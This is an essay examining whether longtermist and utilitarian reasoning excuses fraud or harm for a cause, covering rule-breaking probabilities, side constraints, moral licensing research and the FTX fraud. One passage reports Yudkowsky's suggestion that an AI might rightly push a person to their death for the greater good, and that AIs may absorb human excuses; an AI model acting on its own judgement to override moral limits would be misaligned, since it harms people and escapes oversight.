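| | Breaking the rule is best | Keeping the rule is best | Total |
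|---|---|---|---|
| Person favours breaking it | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Person favours keeping it | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The person favours breaking the rule 5,090 times and is right in 95 of them. The chance that such a judgement is correct is:

(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

A person whose judgments are right 95% of the time in general will be wrong about 98% of the time when they conclude that they should break the rule, because cases in which breaking it would be a mistake are so much more common than cases in which it would be right. To be right even half the time, they would need an accuracy of 99.9%.

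Self-interest makes wrong approvals more likely. If the fraud would also make the person rich, they might approve of it in 30% of the cases where it is a mistake. They would then approve 29,970 bad frauds along with the 95 good ones, so about 0.3% of their approvals would be correct.

Other people's opinions could help a great deal, but only if their mistakes are independent. If three people, each 95% accurate, separately conclude that the rule should be broken, the chance that they are right rises to about 87%. Three colleagues who share the same hopes, information and donor may all make the same mistake, and then their agreement adds almost nothing to the original 2%. Janis's theory is useful here because a close group that takes its own goodness for granted will count that agreement as three independent opinions.

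### What happens when the stakes are astronomical

A 2% chance of being right sounds like a good reason to stop. For someone who maximizes expected value, it isn't enough. They also have to compare how much good the act does if they are right, *G*, with how much harm it does if they are wrong, *L*. Breaking the rule has the higher expected value whenever:

0.019 × *G* > 0.981 × *L*

So *G* must be more than about 53 times *L*. Few ordinary frauds could meet that standard, but astronomical stakes make it easy. Suppose a fraud does as much harm as a thousand deaths but, if the person is right, also lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. On Bostrom's smaller estimate of the future, that reduction is worth ten million expected lives, or 10,000 times the loss. Even if the person accepts that they are probably wrong, the fraud still has a net expected benefit of about 186,000 lives.

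The untrustworthy-judgement argument therefore fails if mistakes do little harm and successes might save the world, but there is no reason to think the harm is that small. An exposed fraud could discredit the people working to prevent extinction, frighten off honest allies, or convince a rival AI company not to trust promises of cooperation. Any of these would raise the chance of extinction, so the losses from a mistaken fraud could be astronomical too.

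In this example, following the rule is better if a mistaken fraud raises the risk of extinction, on average, by more than one fifty-third of the amount by which a justified one would lower it. Assuming a bigger future doesn't change that threshold, since it multiplies the harm and the benefit equally. A scandal could plausibly raise the risk that much, especially in a small field that depends on the trust of governments and a few donors.

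That makes the reply fairly strong, but it depends on another guess by the same person. Someone who wants to go ahead can decide that nobody will find out, or that the public will forget. The damage from a mistake then looks small again, and the ratio goes back above 53. If people can't trust their judgement that a fraud is justified, they can't trust their estimate of the damage if it goes wrong either.

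### Could people stop calculating?

The obvious remedy is to settle on a rule in advance and not reopen the question. The English philosopher R. M. Hare developed a theory of this kind, best known from *Moral Thinking* (1981). His two-level utilitarianism separates everyday moral thinking, in which people follow firm principles they have learned, from critical thinking, in which they ask which principles would have the best results. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could think critically all the time. Hare thought humans should mostly do so in calm moments, and otherwise keep their promises and tell the truth without calculating the results.

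Yudkowsky takes a similar view, writing that "the end does not justify the means" is still consequentialist reasoning, one level up. He imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they help themselves. They would need the opposite rule, because without it they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

Yudkowsky's AI plays the role of Hare's archangel. When a philosopher asks whether to push one person in front of a train to save five, a human could reply that no human can be as certain of the facts as the example requires. Yudkowsky thought this reply was somewhat evasive. He added that a well-designed AI might be right to push, since the tendency to be corrupted by power is a human adaptation that would not arise in its code on its own. But in 2008 he was imagining an AI designed from first principles, and one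 that learned from an enormous amount of human writing could easily pick up human excuses too.

Following a rule consistently also earns trust that no single act can. LessWrong's version of the *ethical injunction* entry gives the example of a murderer who confesses to a priest. Murderers confess only because they expect priests to keep quiet, so if priests told the police whenever that seemed best, there would be no confessions to report. Similarly, a company has access to a customer's deposit only because the customer believes the company will leave it alone. This argument would apply even to someone who weighed consequences with perfect honesty and no bias, if other people could predict their conduct.

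Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a clever person could redo the calculation, this time allowing for bias and for the value of trust. "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" he asked. He advised people to decide before they are tempted whether they are wiser than their principles. He had also noticed that people who revise their ethics for the greater good nearly always make them looser. If they were honestly correcting mistakes, some of them should end up with stricter rules.

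Yet Yudkowsky would not make the rules absolute. He discussed the case of Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry during the Second World War to keep its cargo of heavy water from the German nuclear programme. A watchman had found them on board and let them go because they said they were escaping the Gestapo. The saboteurs considered warning him but didn't, because it might endanger the mission. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he could not criticise what the saboteurs did. He doubted that he could endorse a rule that applied regardless of what a person knew.

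This position is understandable, and most people probably share it. But the gap it leaves is especially serious for people who believe that AI may kill everyone, because they have more reason than most to think of themselves as the saboteurs.

The usual utilitarian defence has the same weakness. *The rights objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) discusses the complaint that utilitarianism seems to license killing innocent people in some hypothetical cases. Utilitarians can answer that such cases almost never arise in real life, where nobody is certain of the facts and other people react. But a person who expects the world to end within a few years may feel that they are in one of those cases.

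Karnofsky had doubts about the two-level approach too. He agreed that honesty and keeping one's options open would serve almost any goal, but he didn't think anyone could prove this convincingly enough to win wide agreement, and he thought an unconvinced minority could do great damage. He also said that he valued honesty partly for its own sake, and would be uneasy about an argument for dishonesty even if he couldn't find the flaw in it.

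### Limits that don't depend on outcomes

Side constraints avoid this calculation. The American philosopher Robert Nozick named them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he distinguished constraints from goals. Someone whose goal is to minimize the number of frauds would commit one to prevent two, but someone who accepts a constraint against fraud would not, because other people's rights limit what they may do, however good their aim.

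A longtermist can accept this without contradiction, and then doesn't need to estimate their own bias or the number of future lives. But they have to give up consequentialism, at least for some acts.

They also have to decide whether the constraint still applies in an emergency. If it is absolute, nobody may tell even one lie to save humanity, and hardly anyone believes that. Nozick himself left open whether constraints may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers think they may. On this view, known as threshold deontology, killing an innocent person is wrong even to save five, but may be permissible to save a million.

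Longtermists have particular trouble with thresholds for permitting harmful means, because a tiny reduction in extinction risk can reach any fixed number of expected lives if the future is large enough. If there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten billion saves a million expected lives, which is enough to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to a billion lives helps only a little, because a reduction of one in ten million would then be enough. With 10³² future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by less than one part in 10²² could pass a threshold equal to the world's present population.

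The best way to fix the constraint is to stop measuring its threshold in expected lives. Breaking it might instead be permissible only if a catastrophe is very likely, the act is very likely to prevent it, and nothing less harmful would work. This would allow harmful means in the familiar emergencies but not for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the galaxy.

Critics could object that longtermists willingly act on tiny probabilities when they give money away. A decent answer is that a grant for AI safety doesn't wrong anybody, so a small chance of success may be reason enough to make it. Defrauding someone does wrong them, so it is reasonable to demand much stronger proof first, as a court does before it sends a person to prison.

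The repaired threshold would stop nearly every real scheme. However, many people in AI safety don't think the probability of catastrophe is tiny, and someone who puts it at 30% may believe the emergency has already arrived. But they will rarely have good evidence that one fraud or killing would prevent the catastrophe, so the threshold depends on their being honest with themselves about that.

MacAskill's "plausibly" suggests that he isn't certain which moral theory is true, and he has long argued that people should take such uncertainty into account. One method is to weight what is at stake on each theory by the probability that the theory is true. If a person thinks there is a 90% chance that fraud is wrong whatever the result, and a 10% chance that only outcomes matter, the second theory may still determine the answer because it counts 10¹⁶ lives. Uncertainty therefore supports the constraint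 only if the person keeps the theory with the largest stakes from determining the answer, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Breaking the rule in secret

Much of the case against harmful means rests on what happens when people find out, so it is weaker when an act can be kept secret. One reader replied to Karnofsky by quoting the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that, with enough secrecy, it may be right to do "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". Sidgwick realised that ordinary people would reject this idea and that their rejecting it is useful, so he concluded that utilitarians should keep the idea itself fairly secret.

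The philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, attacked this in a 1982 lecture as "Government House utilitarianism". He meant that an elite would know the true theory and manage everyone else's morals, like colonial officials ruling from the governor's residence.

In a 2010 paper defending Sidgwick, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accepted that, if consequentialism is true, it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. It would be quite unfair to read this claim about what the theory implies as advice to commit fraud. Still, given Singer's influence on the movement, critics have some basis for raising the problem.

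The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* applies it to EA. If the main reason against breaking a moral rule is that exposure would hurt the cause, breaking it seems wrong mainly because of how other people would react. Someone who expects to keep the act secret can then easily persuade themselves that it isn't so bad.

The best consequentialist reply is again that people are biased, so secrecy should make them more suspicious of a plan. People who plan a secret fraud are likely to overestimate their chances of getting away with it. They have also cut themselves off from anyone who might have told them they were wrong, so they have only their own verdict, which has a 2% chance of being right. But this reply only explains why secret wrongdoing is a bad bet, not what would be wrong with it if it succeeded.

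Sidgwick's view also makes it harder for other people to trust utilitarians. If it can be right to deny in public what you believe in private, a public promise to respect the rules proves little. That suspicion can go too far, since no denial could answer it. But it is a good reason to judge people by their conduct, and to want outsiders to be able to check that conduct.

A few people in the movement have been attracted to the idea of secretly guarding the truth about morality. Another reader of Karnofsky's essay described Derek Parfit's suggestion that most people might do better to believe some other moral theory, while a few keep the truth about consequentialism in reserve in case the popular theory becomes disastrous. "Sometimes I think that this is the purpose of EA," the reader wrote, though he thought the movement should spread virtues and leave utilitarianism alone. This is only one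 forum comment, but it shows how a modest doctrine about human error can lead people to flatter themselves that they are among the few fit to handle the truth.

### Can a movement with utilitarian roots mean it?

After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said that clear-thinking effective altruists should oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and some philosophers wondered whether he could consistently say so. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy website Daily Nous, discussed the question there in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*. He saw nothing incoherent in a version of effective altruism with firm limits on how people may do good. He added that utilitarians since Bentham have tried to bring their theory closer to ordinary morality.

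But Weinberg doubted that the movement's leaders really accepted such limits. He suspected that MacAskill didn't believe, in that simple form, the claim that doing harm is wrong even when it brings about the best outcome, because any philosopher as able as MacAskill could quickly think of counterexamples. He thought that EA was in practice something like utilitarianism, and that nobody should be surprised if it led people away from common-sense morality.

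This argument is weak evidence that longtermists are insincere. A person can sincerely believe in side constraints that have exceptions, as most people do, and MacAskill defended such limits in print before FTX fell, so he was not trying to explain away that scandal. The argument is stronger when applied to what followers are likely to absorb. Weinberg observed that philosophers have developed many subtle kinds of consequentialism, while the public mostly gets "over-the-counter basic utilitarianism". He added that other theories have the same problem, since people have gone on crusades for God and the nearest thing to a popular Kantian movement may be Ayn Rand's.

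Eric Schliesser, an Amsterdam philosopher quoted in Daily Nous, made a more serious criticism. He argued that after every disaster, utilitarians blame the people who applied the theory badly and never ask whether something in utilitarian thinking makes such disasters likely. He found this peculiar, since anyone who cares about consequences ought to consider the consequences of spreading their own theory. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo replied that utilitarians have long done something like this when they distinguish a standard for what makes acts right from a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian could use that distinction to avoid the danger, but we can't infer from it how many do.

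Schliesser's charge is too sweeping in one respect, because Karnofsky had already made much the same point from inside the movement. At the end of his September essay, he argued that spreading the goal of maximizing something can undermine that goal if the people who adopt it become dishonest or turn on one another. After FTX fell, he wrote that he would keep most of the essay but change the part explaining how effective altruists avoid these dangers, which he now thought too reassuring.

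## Do these groups see themselves as specially good, and does that worsen conduct?

Many longtermists and AI safety researchers believe they are among the few people trying to prevent a catastrophe that could end humanity. It is less clear whether they see themselves as better people than others, and plenty of them worry about not being good enough. Critics often suspect them of moral licensing, or behaving worse after doing or recalling something that makes them feel good about themselves. Recent experiments have mostly failed to find that effect. A more credible danger is that people who care deeply about a cause will excuse the harm they do for it.

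### The few who noticed

In April 2026, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* reported on a revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania. The reporter wrote that students like these believe humanity is in danger and that they are almost the only people trying to save it. The club's president, Hazem Hassan, expressed a similar view when he compared worrying about AI to believing that the whole world has cancer when nobody around you agrees. He also said he would be glad to look foolish later if it meant everyone was still alive.

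Another Penn student, Evan Osgood, learned about the problem at the Atlas Fellowship, a 12-day summer programme in Berkeley. In 2022 it chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants and offered them scholarships of up to $50,000. Osgood heard there that the world had only about 100 AI safety researchers. "You could probably fit them all in this one house," he said. The field has since grown a great deal, but a bright 17-year-old might understandably come home from such a programme feeling chosen.

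Most of this is pride in having noticed a danger, not in being good. A doctor who spots an epidemic early may feel cleverer than the health ministry without feeling more virtuous. But feeling cleverer can turn into feeling more virtuous. If any decent person who understood the risk would drop everything to work on it, people who carry on as before must be ignorant, foolish or bad.

In a recent EA Forum post, a member of the movement complained that effective altruists in AI safety tend to assume that people who disagree haven't engaged with the arguments, reason badly, are too frightened to face the truth, or are "actually evil". The writer admitted that this was only an impression. One reader replied that the wider AI safety community was more cautious than that, and also worried about war, pandemics and inequality.

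The argument that brings many people into EA isn't very flattering to them. Peter Singer compared someone who could give to famine relief and doesn't with someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) remembers hearing this from Zachary Robinson, who now runs CEA, and spending the rest of the afternoon with his friends looking for flaws in it. A person who accepts the comparison may feel superior to people who don't give. They may equally decide that they are falling short too, because there is always another child to save and more money to give.

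Brian Berkey, a Penn professor who read Singer's essay at 18, reacted in the second way. He told 34th Street Magazine that he got through college on cheap ramen and shaved as seldom as possible to save money for strangers. The shirt Levov received at an EA conference in New York in October 2025 said that the world is awful, used to be worse, and could be much better, which isn't boastful either.

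### What "value-aligned" means

People in EA use the term "value-aligned" for someone who shares the movement's aims and way of thinking. When Hassan asked on the EA Forum for advice about his club, one person replied that it could help to produce "value-aligned, high-agency kids". EA organisations have looked for the same quality in staff, donors and grant recipients, much as churches and political parties do when they hire. One practical reason is that a charity trying to do as much good as possible with each dollar would rather not keep arguing about its purpose.

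Nobody has clearly defined the term. In 2020, someone who had been in the movement for five years looked for a definition in the writings of its main organisations and couldn't find one. It might mean only that a person wants to do the most good, or it might mean sharing a whole outlook, down to the diet and the favourite blogs. Without a definition, the easiest test for a recruiter is whether the candidate seems like the people already there.

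That member thought the habit reinforced itself. Leaders hire and fund people who think as they do, newcomers trust the leaders because they seem so clever, and an outsider's criticism is ignored unless an insider vouches for it. Several people had privately shared these worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. The movement welcomed small disagreements, which reassured everyone that it could correct itself, but people who disagreed deeply were seen as not getting it. The member said plainly that all this was one person's experience, and a reader pointed out that some of the supposed hero worship was ordinary politeness.

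Still, the word matters because it blurs the difference between trusting a colleague's intentions and trusting their conduct and judgment. A colleague who shares your values presumably means well, but it's easy to forget that they can still be careless, dishonest or wrong. The word is the closest thing in the movement's everyday language to the belief that Janis described. It gives members a reason to check one another less, though its use doesn't show that they do.

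Some recruits notice the pressure and dislike it. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, said CEA had given the club money and mentors she found "proselytize-y". She quit because she felt the movement was using her as an instrument. Samuel Ratnam, who went through another programme for high school students, said its worksheets seemed to "indoctrinate you into an ideology". But he went back to help run the programme, and he now does alignment research and lives in a group house for people in AI safety.

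### Habits of self-criticism

Effective altruists criticise themselves more than most campaigners do. In 2022 they offered $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of the movement, and GiveWell, the charity evaluator, keeps a public list of its mistakes. Individuals can be just as hard on themselves. As a teenager in Egypt, Hassan started a service that helped students in his community apply to college. He said it was very successful, and someone looking for a reason to feel virtuous would have kept it going, but he closed it after deciding that every student he helped had taken another student's place.

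An EA Forum writer who used to campaign on organ transplant policy recalls hearing from several people who wanted to give a kidney to a stranger but were afraid that moral licensing would make them worse people afterwards.

People with these habits don't take their own goodness for granted. But they mostly doubt whether their good deeds do enough good. A group can harshly criticize its own estimates of how many lives malaria nets save and still be lax about how its members treat customers or junior colleagues. A reputation for self-criticism could even give people another reason to trust the group.

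In November 2026 the movement described itself to the news agency AFP, in a report eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson said that EA's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand them and that the movement could explain itself better. Another conference-goer, Shanil Wijesinghe, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who had once found the focus on AI off-putting, said that nobody would take the risk from AI very seriously today without the movement's pioneers.

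Robinson has a point about EA being misunderstood, given that the New York Post had called it a "wacky cult" and a White House memo had accused it of putting shrimp before families. But eNCA also mentions an older complaint, that rich donors in the movement believe they alone know how best to give, and explaining EA better won't necessarily answer it.

In December, Scharpf (2026) made a harsher version of this argument in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. She argued that the technology industry had taken cost-effectiveness research from development economists, claimed it as a new idea, and used it to make reckless money-making look virtuous. Her main examples were Bankman-Fried and Anthropic, which went public in November. Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, while its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential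 risks to humanity".

The Anthropic example is a poor fit for the word "laundering", because a company that describes a danger at length to its investors isn't hiding it. The example better supports a charge of inconsistency, since the company is building the thing it warns about. Scharpf also offers no evidence that a pledge to charity led anybody to take bigger risks, or led the public to forgive them. Psychologists have spent 25 years testing a simpler form of the same idea.

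### Does a good deed license a bad one?

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, reported three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, one group judged five crude statements about "most women", such as "most women are not really smart". A second group judged the same statements about "some women", a wording that made them harder to reject, and a third group judged none. All the students then imagined hiring someone to visit building sites for a cement company, and said whether the job suited one sex better.

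On a seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant the job suited a man better. Men who had just had the chance to reject the blatantly sexist statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who saw the milder versions and 4.6 for men who saw none. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups.

In the second experiment, 132 students first picked the best of five job applicants. For some, the outstanding applicant was a white man, and for others a woman or a black man. Students who had seen an outstanding woman or black man then leaned further towards a man or a white person for a second job (4.8 against 4.4). They seemed to treat their first choice as a credential, although picking the obviously best candidate is hardly proof of virtue.

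The third experiment tested whether students were protecting their reputation or their opinion of themselves. Some made the second choice for a new experimenter who hadn't seen the first. They leaned about as far (4.8) as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), while those without a credential averaged 4.2. From these results, based on only 30 students in three groups, Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves.

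They thought a credential only removes a fear that was holding people back from discriminating, and doesn't make anyone want to discriminate. If something similar happens in AI safety, a good moral self-image might make a researcher who was already tempted to lie more likely to do so, but it wouldn't turn an honest one into a liar.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of moral licensing, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Licensing via Credentials*. A moral credential changes how an act looks, so that aketchy remark from a known anti-racist seems innocent. With a moral credit, the person knows the act is wrong but feels that past good deeds make up for it. There is also some evidence of licensing by proxy, in which people relax their standards because other members of their group have behaved well. That kind would be the most relevant to a movement, since a member could feel excused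 by other people's donations.

For a while, the evidence looked solid. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) and found that people who had done a good deed then behaved worse than people who hadn't, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If you picked one person from each group, the one who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which was a warning sign even then.

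Journals prefer striking results, so small studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this in two ways. They estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, based on how effects shrink as studies become more precise, and got −0.05, meaning no licensing. They also estimated how often journals reject null results, adjusted for the missing ones, and got 0.18. They suspected that the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

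Direct replications have also given the original findings little support. When a group of laboratories repeated the cement company experiment with more than 3,000 people, they found an effect of about 0.15, compared with 0.87 for men in the original. Xiao and colleagues repeated the job applicant experiment online with 932 Americans. Choosing a black applicant made almost no difference to the later choice. Choosing a woman made people *less* inclined to say that the cement job suited a man, the opposite of what Monin and Miller found.

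*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest check. Twenty-two doctoral students on a course at Berkeley drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online, usually with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. This produced 25 findings to compare.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
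| Consistency (good deeds lead to more good deeds) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Two of the 25 replications (8%) succeeded, and one of those results was only marginally significant. The other concerned people who earned money through a platform with a social purpose and then under-reported their income. That sounds uncomfortably close to earning money for charity and cheating along the way, but one clear success in 25 attempts is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

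Defenders of moral licensing can reasonably reply that the effect depends on being observed. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when participants knew that someone could see what they did, and −0.01 when nobody could. People may feel freer to behave badly after they have shown others that they are good. Participants in anonymous online studies have no one to show, which would explain why so many online replications failed.

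The observed group contains only 11 results from 546 people, and the plausible range for the effect runs from zero to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also don't expect large lapses; they write that people won't steal a car after giving to charity. If the effect does depend on being observed, critics of EA should worry less about how virtuous members privately feel and more about their reputation with other people. Members can often see one another's donation pledges, diets and careers, which gives them many ways to build that reputation.

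### Living up to a good opinion of oneself

An older line of research predicts the reverse of licensing, that a good moral self-image improves conduct. People learn what they are like partly by watching what they do, and then try to act consistently with that self-image. Someone who gives blood, for example, comes to see themselves as a blood donor and gives again.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) used 217 results from 31,242 people to examine when good behaviour leads to worse behaviour later (licensing) or to more good behaviour (consistency). Licensing appeared reliably only in studies that gave people a chance to do something bad (an effect of 0.25). Consistency appeared reliably only when researchers asked for a small favour and then a larger one, and it was stronger (0.44). In one such study, people who had agreed to help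 promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up as donors. An EA club that leads a student from free pizza to a donation pledge to a career in AI safety uses much the same method, whether or not anyone planned it.

Nobody can yet predict whether a good deed will lead to licensing or consistency. One popular theory held that recent, concrete deeds lead to licensing, while distant or abstract ones lead to consistency. According to FORRT's *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?*, an entry in a database of replications, Martuza and Kim tested this again in 2024 and found only consistency. Donnelly and colleagues mention another proposal, that good deeds lead to licensing when they require little sacrifice and to consistency when they require a lot. If so, a person who gives away a tenth of their income for life should be less prone to licensing than one who only posts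 about giving.

A third proposal is more worrying for consequentialists. In 2013, Gert Cornelissen and colleagues reported that people who thought about the consequences of their past acts tended to balance good deeds with bad ones, whereas people who thought about rules stayed consistent. This makes intuitive sense, because a good consequence can offset a bad one but can't undo a broken promise. But it would be unwise to rely much on this result, because it comes from the same literature that has replicated so badly.

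Acting consistently with a moral self-image can also cause harm, depending on what people think being good involves. Pride in never lying gives a person a reason to tell the truth, but someone who is proud of doing whatever works, even when squeamish people object, could do something terrible without contradicting their self-image.

### From strangers to colleagues

All these experiments randomly assign who does the good deed first, so a difference between the groups must come from the deed and not from the sort of person who does it. They can show whether a brief boost to moral self-image generally makes people behave worse, and it seems to do so slightly or not at all.

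Experiments on moral licensing are much weaker evidence about a movement than about individuals. The participants are strangers who spend a few minutes on a task, often an imaginary one. Members of EA may share offices, homes and a funder for ten years. Such ties could make licensing stronger, because a reputation for doing good lasts, or weaker, because colleagues would notice a change in conduct. People also choose to join, so any unusual honesty or dishonesty among members could come from the group or from the kind of person it attracts.

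Studies of daily life provide a little evidence. In 2014, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues messaged more than 1,000 people five times a day to ask about good and bad deeds. People who reported a good deed were slightly less likely to report another later that day, but this may only mean that someone who volunteers in the morning doesn't plan to volunteer again in the afternoon.

To find out whether EA makes people behave worse, researchers would need to count the frauds and abuses among its members and among similar people outside it, such as other start-up founders, traders and charity workers. Without such a count, we can infer very little about the rate of misconduct from one enormous scandal and thousands of blameless donors.

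### Excusing harm for a cause

Moral licensing fits poorly with what critics fear most. It predicts that people who feel virtuous will relax and do something selfish, such as cheating on their taxes. Critics usually accuse longtermists of being willing to do harm for the cause because they believe doing so is right.

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in his theory of moral disengagement that most people have moral standards and would feel bad about breaking them, so before they do serious harm they find a way to suspend those standards. They may present the harm as serving a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse, or shift responsibility to someone else. It is unusually easy for longtermists to cite a worthy purpose or a worse harm, since almost any harm looks small beside extinction.

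Researchers have measured this more successfully than licensing, though mostly with questionnaires. A 2014 review of 27 samples, with nearly 18,000 children and teenagers in total, found that those who agreed with more of these excuses were also more aggressive (a correlation of 0.28). The link is modest, and the causation may run both ways, because a child who gets into fights has more need of excuses.

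In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study closer to an organised group, based on questioning 246 staff at three prisons in the American South. Members of the execution teams gave the most moral justifications for the death penalty and took the least personal responsibility. Staff who comforted the condemned prisoners and their families morally disengaged much less. This suggests that people's excuses depend on their job as well as their character. But carrying out executions is very different from working in an AI laboratory, and the study can't show whether the excuses came before or after the job.

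Criminologists describe something similar in the police, called noble cause corruption. An officer who plants evidence on a man they are sure is guilty does it to protect the public, rather than for personal gain like an officer who takes a bribe. In 1980 Carl Klockars named this the Dirty Harry problem, after the 1971 film in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to find out where he has hidden a girl. The film's admirers tend to forget that it is also a warning, since the girl is already dead and the kidnapper goes free because of the detective's methods.

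The measurements for police are cruder. In a Police Foundation survey published in 2000, David Weisburd and colleagues asked 925 American officers whether they agreed with statements about misconduct. More than four in ten agreed that always following the rules is incompatible with getting the job done. About a quarter thought it sometimes acceptable to use more force than the law allows on someone who had assaulted an officer. These answers show that many officers will tolerate rule-breaking, but the survey didn't distinguish noble motives from anger or convenience, and it didn't measure how officers behave.

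In the best-known book on noble-cause corruption, John Crank and Michael Caldero argued that police departments don't have to teach recruits the noble cause, because they hire people who already believe in it. The same may be true of organisations that recruit for value-alignment. Police forces have complaints procedures, courts and defence lawyers to catch officers who go too far, whereas a small charity may have only its trustees to check its staff.

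### Concern for everyone and willingness to harm

In 2018, Guy Kahane and colleagues showed that impartial generosity and willingness to harm some people for the greater good hardly go together in most people. Critics often treat effective altruists' generosity and their supposed ruthlessness as parts of a single utilitarian outlook. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane's team developed, people rate their agreement with nine statements. Five measure impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone equally. One of these is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if you could give it to causes that help others effectively. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

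Among ordinary people, scores on the two parts were only weakly related. Those who cared about everyone equally tended to be more empathetic, while those who accepted instrumental harm scored higher on psychopathic traits. So if a member of the public gives away a kidney or half a salary, we can't infer that they would also push a stranger under a train. If anything, they are more likely to be empathetic.

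Effective altruists aren't a random sample of the public, however. In the movement's own 2019 survey, 81% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism and 3% towards deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and rules. In a survey of professional philosophers, 23% favoured consequentialism and 25% deontology. People who reached utilitarianism by reasoning may accept both halves of it to be consistent, as utilitarian philosophers tend to do on Kahane's scale.

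The movement's survey can't settle this, because a respondent could tick "consequentialism" and still agree with every warning against harmful means that MacAskill and Yudkowsky have given. Scores on the instrumental harm questions from a large, representative group of effective altruists and AI safety researchers would be much better evidence. Separate scores for people who run organisations would also help, since they are the ones in a position to act.

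Even those scores might not predict how people behave. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues showed students two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They told the students that the five mice would get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) 84% of the students pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation said they would. The students' earlier answers to the usual moral dilemmas didn't predict who pressed the button.

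## Did longtermist beliefs contribute to the FTX fraud?

Longtermist beliefs probably contributed to the fraud, though less directly than critics tend to suggest. The trial produced evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried rejected moral rules against lying and stealing, and that his attitude influenced at least one colleague. His ideas about doing good also encouraged the enormous risks that left him with a shortfall to cover. But the trial produced no evidence that he took customers' money to pay for AI safety or any other longtermist cause, and people with no interest in the far future have often committed very similar frauds.

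### What happened to the customers' money

Bankman-Fried controlled both Alameda Research and FTX. Alameda, which he started in 2017, traded cryptocurrency with its own and borrowed money. FTX, which followed in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded with one another. An exchange earns its money from fees and isn't supposed to use customers' deposits, and under FTX's terms of service, customers kept ownership of their assets.

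Alameda had access to customer deposits in two ways. FTX had trouble opening a bank account at first, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. Alameda also had a secret privilege on the exchange. Gary Wang, FTX's other founder, testified that Bankman-Fried had the code changed so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero, and later gave it a credit line of $65 billion. On the day of the code change in July 2019, Bankman-Fried tweeted that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

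In the spring of 2022 crypto prices crashed, and by June lenders were asking Alameda to repay its loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified that he told her to repay them with FTX customers' money. When one lender asked for a balance sheet, she drew up seven versions. She said he chose one that hid about $10 billion borrowed from customers. By her estimate, Alameda took around $14 billion from customers in all and paid some of it back.

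That November a leaked balance sheet frightened customers into withdrawing their money. Bankman-Fried tweeted "FTX is fine. Assets are fine" four days before the company filed for bankruptcy. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

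The jury took less than five hours to find Bankman-Fried guilty, and in March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years. Ellison, Wang and FTX's engineering chief, Nishad Singh, had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Ellison received two years and that Wang and Singh avoided prison. Another executive, Ryan Salame, was sentenced to seven and a half years for campaign finance and money-transmitting offences.

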